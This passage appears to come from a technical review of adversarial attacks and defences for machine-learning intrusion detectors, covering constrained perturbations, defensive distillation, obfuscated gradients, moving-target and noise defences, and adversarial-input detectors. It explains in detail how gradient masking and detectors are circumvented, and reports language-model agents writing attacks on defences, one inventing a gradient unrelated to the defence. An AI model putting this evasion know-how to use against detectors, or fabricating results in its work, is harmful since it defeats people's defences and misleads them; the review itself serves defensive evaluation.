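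Few published attacks suit these conditions. The same review lists 26 attack methods used on intrusion detection and rates only five as ones that might be able to respect the constraints of network traffic. One of the five needs the model's gradients, and two need its confidence scores. The other two, A2PM and DoSBoundary, work with any model, but they need many queries and knowledge of which features the detector uses. So none of the 26 fits an attacker who does not know the features and only occasionally learns whether a flow got through. The review dates from 2023, so it does not cover later attacks. An attacker who can make few queries can also develop the attack on a substitute model, but it must then transfer to the real detector.

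What an attacker can change also depends on where the traffic goes. Someone attacking a web server can pad, split or delay the packets they send, but the replies come from the victim's machine, so the attacker can influence the features that describe those replies only indirectly. Malware that reports from an infected computer to the attacker's own server is harder to defend against, because the attacker controls both ends of the connection.

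White-box results are still the right evidence for whether a defence holds up. Pierazzi and colleagues assume on principle that the attacker has full knowledge, since a defence should not depend on the attacker's ignorance. But these results are poor evidence for how many attackers could evade a particular company's detector today.

### Measuring the size of a change

If visibility cannot limit the attacker's changes, the budget needs another measure. Work on tables often uses the L0 norm, which counts the features that change. Sheatsley and colleagues chose it because an attacker may control only a few features. In the example flow, raising the mean alone changes one feature, padding changes two, and adding packets changes four. The L2 sizes of these changes on the raw features are 30, about 301 and about 1,160. Raising the mean alone is therefore the smallest change under both norms, even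 though it produces an impossible record. Rescaling the columns cannot change this, because padding and adding packets both raise the mean by the same 30 bytes and also change other features.

Mahalanobis distance takes account of how features vary together. It is

d(x, x′) = √((x′ − x)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x′ − x)),

where Σ is the covariance matrix, a table of how strongly each pair of features rises and falls together in the data. Suppose mean size and total bytes each have a standard deviation of 1 after rescaling and a correlation of 0.9. Raising the mean by 1 and leaving the total alone gives an L2 size of 1 and a Mahalanobis distance of 2.29. Raising both by 1 gives an L2 size of 1.41 but a Mahalanobis distance of only 1.03, because the two features normally rise together. This ordering is much closer to what real traffic allows.

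He and colleagues used this distance to count how many altered records were outliers. On Adult, a set of census records for predicting income, nearly all the records altered by FGSM, PGD and a related iterative attack were outliers. The share was 14–34% for the Carlini-Wagner attack and 20–46% for DeepFool, which searches for the shortest path across the decision boundary. Part of the gap comes from the settings, which let FGSM and PGD move each column by up to 0.3 of its range. A record with a low distance can still be invalid, because covariance describes linear trends across the whole dataset and doesn't capture exact rules, such as total bytes equalling packet count times mean packet size. For example, a record with ten packets, 4,000 bytes and a mean of 401 is impossible but would hardly register as unusual.

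Both measures have little to do with how much a change hinders the attacker. In the example flow, adding 1,160 bytes would barely hinder the attacker. Stretching the flow from 2 seconds to 4 would halve the packet rate, but an attacker guessing passwords would then make half as many guesses per hour. Kireev and colleagues (2022), whose approach Ben-Tov and colleagues describe, assign a monetary cost to changing each feature and limit what the attacker can spend. A defender can then compare this budget with what a successful attack would earn. However, someone has to set the costs by hand for every new domain.

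CaFA, built by Ben-Tov and colleagues, replaces the prices with a formula. It divides the change δᵢ to each numerical feature by that feature's range Rᵢ and keeps the largest result, max |δᵢ/Rᵢ|, within a budget, which was 1/30 in the main experiments. The attack is a version of PGD that takes steps in proportion to each feature's range, rounds whole-number features and selects exactly one category for each categorical feature. It runs repeatedly, each time freezing the feature that contributes least, to change as few features as possible. The formula needs no expert, but it treats changing any feature by a thirtieth of its range as the same amount of effort, which is only a rough guess at real costs.

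In the CaFA experiments, changing fewer features also made the altered record more likely to be valid, even when the attack had no access to the relations between features. This is probably because smaller changes disturb fewer of those relations. The datasets covered phishing pages, bank customers and census records, where many columns are only loosely related. But software computes most flow features from the same few packets, so changing only one is often the surest way to produce an impossible record.

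### Learning the rules from data

An expert can write down the rule for mean packet size, but a table with 80 columns has many rules that nobody has listed, so researchers try to learn them from examples. In 2020, Sheatsley and colleagues allowed a feature to occur with a protocol if at least one flow in the training data had both. This method forbids legal combinations that never appeared in the data. It also allows flows whose sizes and counts are inconsistent, because it only links features to protocols and cannot express the arithmetic between them.

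CaFA uses denial constraints, which come from database research. Each one lists conditions that can't all hold at once for a pair of records. For flows, a constraint could rule out any pair with the same packet count in which the flow with the larger mean packet size doesn't also have more total bytes. The impossible record from the table breaks this constraint when compared with the original flow, because both have ten packets and 4,000 bytes but their means are 430 and 400. Checking the constraint requires no multiplication, but it catches the error only if the data contains a suitable flow for comparison.

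We can judge a set of learned rules by its completeness (the share of real records that obey the rules) and its soundness (the share of deliberately corrupted records that the rules reject). Ben-Tov and colleagues compared several sets on the bank data. An older method, which Sheatsley's group used in later work, produced 51,000 rules with 99.1% completeness but only 7.9% soundness. A set of 5,000 denial constraints had 88.3% completeness and 75.1% soundness. A very large set rejected every corrupted record but also 85.6% of the real ones.

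These figures matter for the results below because most papers call an altered record "feasible" if it obeys the learned rules. When soundness is 7.9%, that label is weak evidence that the record is feasible. Low completeness causes the opposite error, because the rules forbid traffic that an attacker can use. The same trade-off affects any detector that rejects records for breaking constraints.

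### Whether constraints protect a model

For a fixed perturbation budget, constraints can only help the defender, because they only remove options from the attacker. But changes to a table or a network flow don't have to escape human notice, so the attacker can use a larger budget and, for example, double the size of a flow if the attack still works. Whether constrained data is safer than images therefore has to be tested, and the published results conflict.

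Attacks designed for images mostly ignore the constraints that make a table record valid. He et al. ran five of them against four models on 11 tables, with no domain constraints and no network data. Against neural networks on the Adult census dataset, four of the attacks changed most of the numerical columns and almost none of the categorical ones, while the fifth, PGD, changed about half of the categorical columns. Adult has eight categorical features spread over 99 one-hot columns, so two valid records can differ in at most 16 of them, and a typical record altered by PGD cannot be valid. The benchmark shows how models react to unconstrained changes, but not whether constraints would have protected them.

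It also shows that a poorly tuned attack can make a model look robust. On a particle-physics dataset, the success rate of one iterative attack fell from 100% to about 40% as the budget grew, because the steps were too large. With smaller steps and more of them, the success rate stayed high.

*On the Robustness of Domain Constraints* (2021), a follow-up by Sheatsley's group, concludes that constrained domains are inherently more robust. The group tested learned rules on intrusion and phishing data and found that up to 82% of the examples from PGD broke them. Moving the altered records to points that obeyed the rules restored 34% of the model's accuracy in one domain. But an attack that first ignores the rules and then repairs the record is not strongly adaptive, because the repair can push the record back across the decision boundary. A better attack would respect the rules while it searches.

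The group's earlier experiments had used such an attack, called AJSMA. It repeatedly selects the feature with the most influence on the prediction, moves it up or down, and then adjusts the rest of the record to match. If it changes the service of a UDP flow to FTP, a file-transfer service that runs over TCP, it also switches the protocol to TCP and zeroes every feature that a TCP flow can't have. Sheatsley and colleagues compared two network datasets, NSL-KDD and UNSW-NB15, with two image datasets, MNIST and a collection of German traffic signs. AJSMA succeeded more than 95% of the time on both the network data and the images. In one NSL-KDD run, it changed only about four of the 123 columns on average. Even when the attacker controlled just five features chosen at random, about half of the attempts succeeded.

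They also built an attack that takes less computation because it doesn't run a new search for each flow. It counts which features AJSMA changes most often and applies the most common changes to every new flow. This fooled most of the model types they tried more than 80% of the time. An attacker with the limited access described above could prepare these changes in advance on a substitute model.

These results are good evidence that rules about protocols and categories do not protect a model, but weaker evidence that real attacks would get through. AJSMA often changed the service to IRC, a chat protocol, because most IRC flows in the dataset are benign. An attack on a web server cannot become a chat connection and still hit its target. The detector was also poor to begin with, missing 2,532 of 6,416 attack flows in the same NSL-KDD run before they were altered. The results on UNSW-NB15 are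 also limited by Flood's finding that a crude change to two features evades every model on that dataset.

CaFA offers a more direct test of the 2021 conclusion, because Ben-Tov and colleagues attacked a phishing detector under the same type of learned rules. They report that 87.6% of their altered records both obeyed the rules and fooled the model, while the best figure in the earlier work was 60%. Before any repair, 77.7% of CaFA's records met both conditions, compared with 3.3% for a tuned version of ordinary PGD. The comparison with the earlier work is imperfect, since its code was not public and their reimplementation of one of its attacks reached only 32.4%. Still, much of the apparent protection seems to have come from testing with attacks that handled mixed features badly.

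Because obeying such rules proves little, Ben-Tov and colleagues also took 11 real phishing pages that their detector had caught and tried to edit each page by hand to match the altered features. They succeeded with up to about 55% of the pages, which then evaded the detector and looked the same as before. Adding the denial constraints did not improve on changing as few features as possible, because the learned rules missed some finer dependencies between types of link. Eleven pages is a very small sample, but flow experiments need the same kind of test, in which researchers build the altered traffic, send it and check that the attack still works.

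## Parameter protection

FGSM, PGD and the Carlini-Wagner attack all use the model's gradients, so a defender can try to stop them by removing the gradients, distorting them or varying them from one input to the next. As with rounding, most of the adversarial examples usually remain, and the attacker only needs another way to find them. On images, attackers have nearly always found one. It is less clear whether they would for network traffic, where an attacker may learn so little about the detector that hiding slightly more could help the defender.

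### Defensive distillation

Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, introduced the best-known defence of this kind. It works on the last step of a neural network. The network computes one number per class, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits z into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T).

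T is the temperature, which is normally 1. Raising it brings the probabilities closer together. If there are two classes and their logits differ by 5, the less likely class gets a probability of 0.7% at T = 1 and 44% at T = 20.

Defensive distillation has four steps:

1. Train a network on the ordinary labels at a high temperature, such as T = 20.
2. Run it on the training data and record the probabilities it gives, which are called soft labels. A badly written 7 might get 0.6 for "7" and 0.4 for "1", whereas its ordinary label is just "7".
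3. Train a second network of the same design on the soft labels, at the same temperature.
4. Set T back to 1 and use the second network to make predictions.

Papernot and colleagues hoped this would produce a smoother model. The derivative of the softmax contains a factor of 1/T, so the outputs change less with the input at a high temperature. They argued that the weights would keep this low sensitivity after T returned to 1, but acknowledged that this needed more formal analysis.

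Defensive distillation looked very effective in its first tests. These used JSMA, an attack that changes a few pixels by a large amount, to try to turn each of 100 MNIST digits into each of the nine other digits. The attack succeeded 95.89% of the time on the undefended network, 1.34% at a distillation temperature of T = 20 and 0.45% at T = 100. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, the success rate fell from 87.89% to 5.11% at T = 100. Accuracy on clean images changed by less than 1.4 percentage points. *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* (Papernot and McDaniel, 2016) then reported that the defence also worked against FGSM.

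Much of this success came from rounding. Training at T = 20 divides every logit by 20, so the network learns logits about 20 times larger to produce the same probabilities. A gap of 5 between the logits of two classes in an ordinary network becomes a gap of about 100 in the distilled network. At T = 1, the less likely class then has a probability of e⁻¹⁰⁰, or about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴.

With two classes, the size of the loss gradient is this probability multiplied by the gradient of the logit gap. The probability is 0.0067 in the ordinary network, so distillation shrinks it by a factor of more than 10⁴¹, while the gradient of the gap grows only about 20 times. The smallest number that 32-bit arithmetic stores at full precision is about 1.2 × 10⁻³⁸, so the computer will usually round the gradient to zero. The gradient's sign is then also zero, so FGSM leaves the image unchanged. Papernot and colleagues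 had measured this effect at T = 100, where the average gradient was below 10⁻⁴⁰ for 7,908 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, compared with 8 images without distillation. They took this as evidence that the model had become less sensitive.

### Getting the gradient back

The network predicts the class with the largest logit, and multiplying every logit by 20 does not change which one is largest. An attacker can therefore divide the logits by T before the softmax to get a usable gradient without changing the decision boundary.

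Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, attacked distilled networks on MNIST. The absolute values of the logits summed to 5.8 on average in an ordinary network and 482 in one distilled at T = 100. After they divided the logits by 100 and made two smaller changes to JSMA, the attack reached its chosen class for 96.4% of images, changing about 36 pixels on average. On an undistilled network, the same attack succeeded for 86% of images and changed 45 pixels on average. They had tuned the attack for distilled networks, so the comparison is not quite fair, but it shows no sign that distillation helped.

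The Carlini-Wagner attack avoids the softmax altogether. To move an image into class t, it minimises the size of the change plus a constant times

max(maxᵢ≠ₜ zᵢ − zₜ, −κ).

The first term is the highest score among the other classes minus the score of t. Its gradient doesn't shrink when the softmax probabilities approach 0 and 1. The constant κ sets the margin by which t's score must exceed the others. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* reports that the attack always succeeded against distilled networks, on both datasets and under all three norms tested.

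The attack had to change the images more, with the average L2 size of the change rising from 1.76 to 2.2 on MNIST and from 0.33 to 0.60 on CIFAR-10. The paper treats this as almost no protection. The CIFAR-10 figure nearly doubled, but 0.60 is still equivalent to shifting every pixel value in an image by only about 1% of its range. Raising the temperature did not help either. For MNIST networks trained at temperatures from 1 to 100, the correlation between temperature and the size of the change was −0.05.

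Dividing the logits by T did not make FGSM succeed, and the paper does not explain why. Rounding therefore can't be the only reason FGSM failed, although the failure of a single-step attack is weak evidence of robustness.

An attacker can also avoid relying on the distilled network's gradients by crafting adversarial examples on a substitute network. Papernot and colleagues acknowledged in their original paper that skilled attackers could train their own networks to do this, and the later tests on MNIST confirmed that it works. Between two ordinary networks, nearly all adversarial examples transferred once κ reached 20. Against a distilled network, κ had to reach 40, so the attacker needed examples with a larger margin, but these still transferred.

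*Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018), a survey, noted that distillation could count as gradient masking. *A Tutorial on Adversarial Learning Attacks and Countermeasures* (2022) reports that distillation made little or no difference to robustness in a test on networks that process text. It also describes a revised version of distillation, with which some of the original inventors tried to avoid the masking problem.

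### Obfuscated gradients

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) found the same weakness in other defences, in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*. They examined the nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a major machine-learning conference, that claimed white-box robustness without a proof. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, the paper's term for gradient masking that follows from the design of the defence. They broke six of these completely and the seventh partly, while keeping to the threat model in each defence's own paper.

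They found three causes, and a way around each.

Shattered gradients come from operations with no useful derivative, such as rounding. Attackers can get around them with Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA). The attacker runs the defence unchanged to compute the output, but replaces the operation with a smooth approximation when computing the gradient. In the earlier linear detector, rounding hardly changes a feature, so the attacker can treat its derivative as 1. The gradient is then (2, −1, 0.5), and FGSM finds the same evasive input as it did without rounding. The real operation has to stay in the forward computation. When Athalye and colleagues used the smooth version for both the output and the gradient, the attack became much weaker or failed.

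Defences that add randomness to the input or the network produce stochastic gradients. A gradient from one random draw may point in a poor direction for the next. Expectation over Transformation (EOT) averages the gradient over many draws to look for a change that works on average. Averaging 100 independent draws cuts the random error by a factor of ten. The attacker has to know how the defender generates the randomness, but not which draw comes next.

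Vanishing and exploding gradients often come from defences that repeatedly adjust an input before classifying it, because computing a gradient through these adjustments is like computing it through an extremely deep network. The attacker can avoid computing this gradient by searching only among inputs that the adjustment would leave unchanged. If a defence moves every image to the nearest "natural" one, for instance, the attacker searches among natural images.

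Without the adversarial training that some of the papers had added, four of the seven defences had a robust accuracy of 0%, and the other three had 5%, 9% and 55%. The two defences that did not rely on obfuscated gradients both used forms of adversarial training. Their robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 47% and 15%, the second under a smaller perturbation budget.

Gradient masking also leaves signs that a tester can look for without designing a new attack. An attacker with more knowledge, more steps or a larger perturbation budget should do at least as well as one with less. If FGSM beats PGD, or a black-box attack beats a white-box one, the gradients are probably misleading. The same is true if random guessing finds adversarial examples that a gradient attack misses, or if a much larger budget doesn't raise the success rate. With an unlimited budget, any attack should succeed every time, because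 the attacker can replace the input entirely. Distilled networks show the black-box sign, since adversarial examples made on an ordinary network fool them while simple attacks on their own gradients fail. Athalye and colleagues caution that these signs may not reveal every case.

### The case for adaptive evaluation

Athalye and colleagues point out that one successful attack is enough to break a defence, so showing that a defence works means ruling out every attack. This is the main reason to test defences with adaptive attacks.

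Researchers largely accepted this argument, but running an adaptive attack was not enough to show that a defence worked. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) examined 13 defences from three leading conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS. The designers had all tried adaptive attacks on their own defences, but Tramèr and colleagues broke all 13. No single strategy would have worked on every defence, and they concluded that adaptive attacks "*cannot* be automated" because each one needs careful tuning.

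Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) have since tested that conclusion with language models. In *AutoAdvExBench*, they gave language-model agents the code of 75 image defences and asked them to write working attacks. Of the defences, 51 came from researchers' public code, and 24 were clean, simplified versions from a self-study course. An attack counted as successful if it cut the defended model's accuracy to less than half its accuracy on unmodified images.

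In the first published results, from March 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet broke 11 of the 51 real defences and 13 of the 24 exercises. The older Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 18 of the exercises but fewer of the real defences. The agents worked in four stages. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 31 of the 51 real defences to run on an input in the required form, obtained gradients for 22 of them, and then broke 13 with FGSM and 11 with PGD. In one case, the agent invented a gradient unrelated to the defence for an operation that had no derivative. When a defence had obfuscated gradients that sent PGD in the wrong direction, the agent never found the right fix. Gradient masking therefore delayed these automated attackers, even though human experts had published ways around it seven years earlier.

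The agents also failed to break any of the 16 defences written for the first version of TensorFlow, a machine-learning library, because they kept calling functions that version did not have. A defence can therefore survive on this benchmark for reasons unrelated to robustness. Successful attacks also call for some caution, because the researchers sometimes simplified a defence or may have used poor settings for it.

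In the final version of their paper, Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) report that the strongest ensemble of agents broke 87% of the exercises and 37% of the real defences. These figures are for 2025 models, and current ones would probably do better. *Claudini* (2026) reports that an automated research agent found white-box attacks on language models that outperform more than 30 existing methods.

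At least part of the work that Tramèr and colleagues thought needed an expert can now be done without one. In the March 2025 tests, an attempt on one defence cost between $0.51 and $3.74 in model fees. At that price, defenders can no longer assume attackers will be unwilling to write a custom attack, and designers have little excuse for not trying one on their own defences.

### What secrecy can still buy

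All these breaks assume that the attacker has the model, or at least a good substitute. Proponents of parameter protection usually reply that many attackers have neither and can make only a few queries.

Suppose such an attacker faces a detector that uses 80 features and returns a score. Estimating one gradient takes 81 queries, one as a baseline and one for each feature, so forty steps of PGD take 3,240. If the defender adds enough noise that each query must be made 100 times, the attacker needs 324,000. Against an intrusion detector, each query is a flow that may raise an alarm, and the defender can also watch for series of similar queries. An attacker who sees only whether a flow got through, without a score, needs a less direct search.

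This burden largely disappears if a substitute model works well, because the attacker can do the whole search offline. The value of secrecy therefore depends on how closely the attacker can reproduce the detector's training data. Public datasets may not closely resemble a particular company's traffic, which favours the defender, but an attacker who has already broken into the network can record that traffic directly. Secrecy is also easy to lose, because a single leak of the model removes the protection and the defender may not know about it.

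In a secret-key defence, the defender assumes that the attacker knows the design and tries to keep secret only a key that part of the processing depends on, such as a random choice of which features to combine. If the key leaks, the defender can pick a new one and retrain. The idea comes from cryptography, but a wrong key is more useful to an attacker here than in decryption, where it produces nonsense. An attacker who trains a detector with the wrong key still gets a detector for the same attacks. It may make similar mistakes to the defender's model, and adversarial examples can transfer between the two. A fixed key also doesn't stop an attacker who searches for adversarial examples by querying the detector, because the detector applies the key to every query.

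### Tree ensembles and search

Many intrusion detectors have no useful gradients, so they have gradient masking that was not designed as a defence. A decision tree compares features with thresholds, for example by testing whether the mean packet size is below 427 bytes, and a random forest takes a vote among many trees. A small change to a feature either crosses a threshold or has no effect, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere, as it was with rounding.

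A white-box attacker can read the thresholds from the model, so they don't need gradients. An attacker without the model can search for the thresholds. Suppose a detector flags the earlier flow, which has a mean packet size of 400 bytes, because of the threshold at 427. The attacker pads the packets to a mean of 480 and gets through. Further attempts at 440, 420, 430 and 425 show that the threshold lies between 425 and 430. A real forest has many thresholds on many features, so the search takes longer, but each response from the detector still helps.

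Attackers can also craft adversarial examples on one model and use them against another. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* cites earlier work in which adversarial examples for neural networks also fooled random forests. In Flood's tests on network data, described earlier, few examples transferred from a neural network to decision trees. The trees were still not robust, because the cruder method of copying benign values fooled them. Making trees robust requires changing how they learn, which falls under robust training.

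### Moving the decision boundary

A moving target defence keeps changing the system so that what an attacker learns soon goes out of date. For example, if a defender has five detectors and picks one at random for each flow, a disguised flow that fools three of them gets through 60% of the time. If the attack needs ten such flows, all ten get through with probability 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. The attacker can look for a disguise that fools all five detectors, which is EOT applied to a set of models. But that disguise may need a larger change to the flow, which can stop a network attack from working.

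Ke He's thesis, *Adversarial Attacks, Defences and Visualisation for AI-based NIDS*, applies this idea to intrusion detection. He first built an attack called Liuer Mihou, which works in the problem space because it generates packets that an attacker can replay on a network. It completely evaded detectors based on deep neural networks, such as Kitsune, but was less effective against conventional models.

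He responded to it with Moving Target Defense as Adversarial Defense (MTD-AD), which randomly varies the decision boundary, as described earlier. The trade-off he found between evasion and harm is what we would expect if a disguise has to work against many boundaries at once. This trade-off may also give the defence an advantage over random defences for images, because an image attacker loses nothing by making a larger change within the budget.

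The benefit of a moving boundary depends on the feedback that the attacker gets. If the attacker learns from repeated attempts, each result describes a boundary that may since have changed. An attacker who gets no feedback and prepares everything on a substitute model has no earlier results to go out of date, so moving the boundary helps only by making its current position uncertain. An adaptive test of MTD-AD would give the attacker the full range of boundaries and let the search optimise evasion and harm together. Detectors with more complex boundaries were also found to be more accurate but less robust, so the choice of detector matters as well as the way it varies.

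### Corrupting the attacker's feedback

In *Behavior-Aware and Generalizable Defense Against Black-Box Adversarial Attacks for ML-Based IDS*, Ennaji, Benkhelifa and Mancini (2025) propose Adaptive Feature Poisoning (AFP), a defence against attackers who learn by probing. Despite its name, AFP does not involve poisoning training data. They assume that the attacker has no access to the model or its scores, but can see whether it labels a flow benign or malicious, or infer this from signs such as response time.

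AFP first records normal traffic together with measurements such as response time and processor use. It then watches for sudden changes in these measurements, which might indicate probing. When it finds one, it checks which traffic features have moved away from normal and adds random noise to them before the detector classifies the flow. The noise for feature i lies between −εᵢ and εᵢ, where

εᵢ = ε₀ + α · dᵢ.

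Here ε₀ is a minimum noise level, dᵢ measures how far the feature has moved from normal, and α sets how strongly the defence responds. With ε₀ = 2 bytes, α = 0.5 and a deviation of 10, the noise is at most 7 bytes either way. The noise changes only the numbers that the detector receives, not the packets.

Ennaji and colleagues tested AFP using a random forest and the CSE-CIC-IDS2018 dataset. Without an adversarial attack, the forest was 99.25% accurate and flagged 97% of attack flows. They then ran three adversarial attacks: slow probing, transfer from a substitute model, and a search for the decision boundary. In the table, attack recall is the share of attack flows that the detector flags.

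| Attack | Accuracy without AFP | Accuracy with AFP | Attack recall without AFP | Attack recall with AFP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow probing | 85.2% | 89.1% | 18% | 3% |
| Transfer | 25.5% | 61.5% | 95% | 42% |
| Boundary search | 17.0% | 90.0% | 10% | 1% |

Attack recall falls in all three tests, so the detector misses more attacks with the defence than without it. Accuracy rises in all three, which Ennaji and colleagues present as a recovery. The test set for slow probing has 1,314,720 flows, of which 143,849 are attacks. A detector that labels every flow benign would be 89.06% accurate on it, which is exactly the accuracy with AFP before rounding. The accuracy gain comes from fewer false alarms, and about 97% of attacks go undetected.

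The other two tests also have problems. The transfer attack mainly caused false alarms. The detector still flagged 95% of attack flows before AFP was applied, so this is a poor test of protection against evasion. The paper also gives two accuracies for this attack with AFP, 61.5% in a table and 89.1% in the text. The boundary search used only 100 flows, and the text describes attack recall as improving, although the reported figures show a fall from 10% to 1%.

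It's also unclear how much traffic AFP altered. Ennaji and colleagues say it acted on only 100 flows, or less than 0.01% of the total. But the accuracy gain under slow probing amounts to about 50,000 flows. Adding noise to 100 flows cannot change the labels of 50,000, so the defence must have altered far more traffic in that test. Ennaji and colleagues warn that leaving AFP on all the time risks pushing all attacks into the benign class, and the results closely resemble that outcome.

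No test used an attack designed with knowledge of AFP. An obvious one is to repeat each probe. In the tree example above, a flow with a mean of 430 bytes gets through if the noisy value stays above 427. With noise of up to 7 bytes either way, this would happen about 71% of the time, so a majority vote over a dozen or so repeats would usually give the right answer. If the noise makes the detector miss more attacks, as it did in these tests, an attacker might do even better by sending clumsy probes to trigger the defence before the real attack.

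The assumption about feedback is also questionable for many networks. A detector that only monitors a copy of the traffic does not delay the packets, so an outsider can learn little from its response time. In that case, AFP has less information to protect, but its noise can still make the detector miss attacks.

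## How adversarial inputs are detected

Hiding a model's gradients rarely stops attackers from finding adversarial examples, so a defender may try to recognise the altered inputs when they arrive. A detector computes a suspicion score for each input and rejects the input if the score exceeds a threshold. Otherwise, the system uses the classifier's prediction.

### Scoring a detector

The true positive rate is the share of adversarial inputs that the detector rejects, and the false positive rate is the share of unaltered inputs that it rejects. Lowering the threshold raises both. Suppose 100 of a million inputs are adversarial, and a detector has a true positive rate of 98% and a false positive rate of 4%. It rejects 98 adversarial inputs and about 40,000 unaltered ones, so only about one rejection in 400 is correct. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017)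 recommends that researchers report at least the true positive rate at a false positive rate of 1%.

Neither rate measures how often attacks succeed, because a successful attack has to pass the detector and also fool the classifier. If 90 of 100 attempts fool the classifier and the detector rejects 80 of those 90, the success rate is 10%. An adaptive attacker might fool the classifier in only 40 of 100 attempts, but if the detector rejects just 5 of those 40, the success rate is 35%.

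### What detectors measure

The most direct approach is to train a second network to tell altered inputs from natural ones. The defender runs a known attack on the training images, labels the results "adversarial" and the originals "natural", and trains the network on both. In a version by Metzen and colleagues, the detector's input is the values inside the classifier's layers instead of the image. However, a trained detector mostly learns what particular attacks look like. When Carlini and Wagner rebuilt the Metzen detector, it caught 99% of the examples from FGSM and JSMA. Against the Carlini-Wagner attack, their best version caught 81% and also rejected 28% of unaltered images, although the attack was not designed to evade it.

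A density-based detector measures how close an input lies to normal data. It usually works with h(x), the values in the classifier's last hidden layer, because similar objects tend to have similar values there. If the classifier assigns x to class t, the kernel density method from *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts* (2017) computes

K(x) = (1/n) Σ exp(−‖h(x) − h(s)‖² / σ²).

The sum runs over the n training images s of class t, and σ sets how quickly an image's influence fades with distance. The detector rejects x if K(x) is too low. Suppose σ = 1 and there are three training images, whose single hidden values are 0.8, 1.0 and 1.2. An input with a hidden value of 1.1 has a density of 0.96, while an input with a hidden value of 3 has 0.02.

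*A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (2018) uses Mahalanobis distance to compare a network's internal activations with those typical of each class. For each layer, the method estimates a mean for every class and one covariance matrix shared by all classes. It finds the class mean nearest to the input, shifts the input slightly towards it, and records the remaining distance. A logistic regression then combines the distances from all layers to decide whether the input is adversarial.

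Feature squeezing compares the classifier's predictions on an input and on a simplified copy. Xu, Evans and Qi (2017), in *Feature Squeezing*, made the copies by reducing the number of brightness levels and by smoothing, for example by replacing each pixel with the median of its neighbourhood. The score is

s(x) = ‖g(x) − g(q(x))‖₁,

where q is the simplification, g gives the class probabilities and the L1 norm adds up the absolute differences. If the probabilities are (0.9, 0.1) for the original and (0.2, 0.8) for the copy, the score is 0.7 + 0.7 = 1.4, out of a possible 2. With several simplifications, the detector uses the largest score. The defender needs no adversarial examples to set the threshold, only unaltered images, of which at most 5% may exceed it.

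This method takes little computation, and it caught 98.2% of successful adversarial examples on MNIST, 84.5% on CIFAR-10 and 85.9% on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The false positive rates were 4.0%, 4.9% and 8.3%. FGSM was the hardest attack to catch, even though it is the crudest. On CIFAR-10, the detector caught only 20.8% of FGSM examples but at least 98% of Carlini-Wagner examples. Xu and colleagues suspect that FGSM's larger changes survive the simplification. With stricter thresholds, detection fell to 78.8% on MNIST at a false positive rate of 0.4%, and to 61.9% on CIFAR-10 at 1.28%.

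Another way to measure how normal an input is uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then rebuilds it. *MagNet* (2017) trains one on normal images only and rejects any input with a large reconstruction error, which is the distance between the input and its rebuilt version. For example, if two neighbouring pixels are always equal in normal images, the autoencoder might store only their average. It would then rebuild (0.5, 0.5) exactly, but it would also turn (0.7, 0.3) into (0.5, 0.5), an L2 error of 0.28. If an attacker instead raised both pixels to 0.7, the autoencoder would rebuild them exactly, so the error would be zero and this test would miss the change.

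Xu and colleagues compared MagNet with feature squeezing at equal false positive rates. On MNIST, MagNet detected 95.6% of successful adversarial examples, far more than feature squeezing did. On CIFAR-10 it detected only 50.5%, and feature squeezing did better. They also point out that a white-box attacker can compute gradients through all of MagNet.

### Purification

A system can also classify the autoencoder's rebuilt image instead of rejecting the original. This approach, called purification, suits systems that must give an answer for every input, but it gives no warning when the repair fails.

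Most recent purifiers use diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step. DiffPure, the method in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (2022), adds random noise to the image, then uses a pretrained diffusion model to remove the noise. The added noise should drown out the perturbation, and the model should restore the picture from what it has learned about ordinary images.

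The defender has to choose how much noise to add. Too little leaves part of the perturbation in place, and too much removes details that the classifier needs or changes what the picture shows (Wesego and Rooshenas, 2026, *TARO*). Even a well-chosen amount may not recover the original. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) compared how the output responds to small changes before and after purification, and concluded that purifiers mostly smooth or redirect a perturbation and rarely reverse it.

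### Ten detectors and three attackers

Carlini and Wagner used MNIST and CIFAR-10 to test ten detectors from seven papers against three kinds of attacker. The first did not know a detector was present. The second knew everything about the detector. The third knew how the defender had trained it but had neither the trained detector nor its exact training data. All three used the targeted L2 form of the Carlini-Wagner attack.

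Six of the ten detectors did much worse than believed even against the first attacker. On CIFAR-10, 80% of adversarial images had a higher kernel density than the image they came from, so a density threshold could not work. Hendrycks and Gimpel's detector, based on principal components (the main directions in which a set of images varies), worked on MNIST because the border pixels of a digit are almost always black and the attack made them slightly lighter. This difference disappeared on CIFAR-10, whose photographs have no such border.

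The second attacker needs a single objective that covers both the classifier and the detector. For a separate detection network, Carlini and Wagner built a combined network that outputs the classifier's ten logits and one extra value. The extra value is the largest logit multiplied by 1 + d, where d is the detector's output and is positive for "adversarial". If the largest logit is 8, d = 0.5 gives an extra value of 12 and the input counts as adversarial, while d = −0.5 gives 4 and the classifier's label stands. An ordinary targeted attack on the combined network therefore has to fool both the classifier and the detector. For kernel density detection, they added a penalty to the objective whenever the density fell below the median for training images.

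The table gives the average L2 change that this attacker needed with some of the detectors.

| Detector | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.05 | 0.169 |
| Extra "adversarial" class | 2.26 | Less than 5% more |
| Separate network reading the image | 2.31 | Less than 5% more |
| Network reading inner layers | Not designed for MNIST | 0.227 |
| Kernel density | 3.81 | Fails without an adaptive attack |
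| Dropout uncertainty | 3.68 | 1.1 |

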